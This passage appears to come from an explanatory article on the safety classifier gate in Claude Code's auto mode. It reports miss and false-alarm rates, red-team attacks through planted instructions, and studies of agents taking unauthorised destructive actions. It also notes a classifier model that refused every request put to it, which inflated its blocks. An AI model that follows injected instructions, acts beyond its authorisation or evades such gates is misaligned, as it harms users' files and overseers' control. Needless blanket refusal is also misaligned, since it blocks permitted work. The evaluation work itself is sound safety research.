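Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how common such harm is across all sessions in either mode.

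Two outside tests used deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository was public, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic does not report how this change affected the false-alarm rate.

In the other test, the company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models through planted instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, or about 2 in 2,160. The models resisted nearly all of the attacks on their own, so there were almost none left for the gate to catch.

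### Newer tests of the gate

Auto mode began as a research preview for one type of subscription and became the default on most individual and team plans in August. By December, new interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code started in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic has not published new error rates to replace 0.4% and 17%, but two studies from the autumn give figures for later versions.

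Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested how well a gate can identify dangerous commands from their text. They built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a project's own tool, and the tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but harmless code inside the tool. A gate that reads only the request and command receives identical input for both versions, so at any threshold it should block about as many safe tasks as dangerous ones.

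Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the safe twins. With it on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no gate. Wu and colleagues ran the official Claude Code program but used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, as the classifier, so these are not the error rates of the product as sold. But any model in the same position would also fail on the twins.

Their own gate, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what it changes and shows the record to a language model. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state. The table compares three versions of this approver, all of which also read the conversation.

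| What the approver knows about the command's effects | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| A prediction by the same model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The effects observed in the isolated copy | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the consequences reduced harm but didn't lower the false-alarm rate, because the approver was still unsure and blocked most of the safe twins. Observing the consequences in a trial run kept false alarms within a tight budget. Trial runs work only for effects that Caper can undo. It can't undo a sent email, so it cuts off the network during the trial.

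In November, Yang and colleagues repeated the tasks with ambiguous instructions on a newer version of Claude Code, whose classifier ran on Sonnet 5. The gate missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%). The miss rate fell from 70.3% in the April test and the false-alarm rate rose slightly from 31.9%, so the newer version may simply block more. The gate blocked 46% of unauthorised actions and 37% of authorised ones, but with only 24 unauthorised actions, that difference could easily be chance. On banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo, where all the recorded actions were authorised, the gate blocked about 12%, 30 times the false-alarm rate that Anthropic reported in March.

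When Yang and colleagues substituted a stronger classifier, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but false alarms on the AgentDojo actions rose from 23 to 134 of 224. Opus 5.5 had refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. Judged by detection rate alone, the broken second stage would have looked like a large improvement.

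Telling the gate the rules did reduce both misses and false alarms, which moving a threshold can't do. For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions that Yang and colleagues collected from three coding agents, neither the request nor any earlier output contained the rule that the action broke. They added one sentence to each request, stating for example that the agent could delete only test files belonging to a particular user and project. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false-alarm rate from 42% to 2%. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so real users, who may forget a rule or state it badly, should expect a smaller improvement.

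The rules also changed what the agents tried to do. When Yang and colleagues reran the 128 tasks with the added sentences, Claude Code proposed no unauthorised actions, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, the classifier rereads rules stated in conversation from the transcript at every check, so a rule is lost if Claude Code removes that message while shortening a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a permanent rule in the settings for anything the agent must never do.
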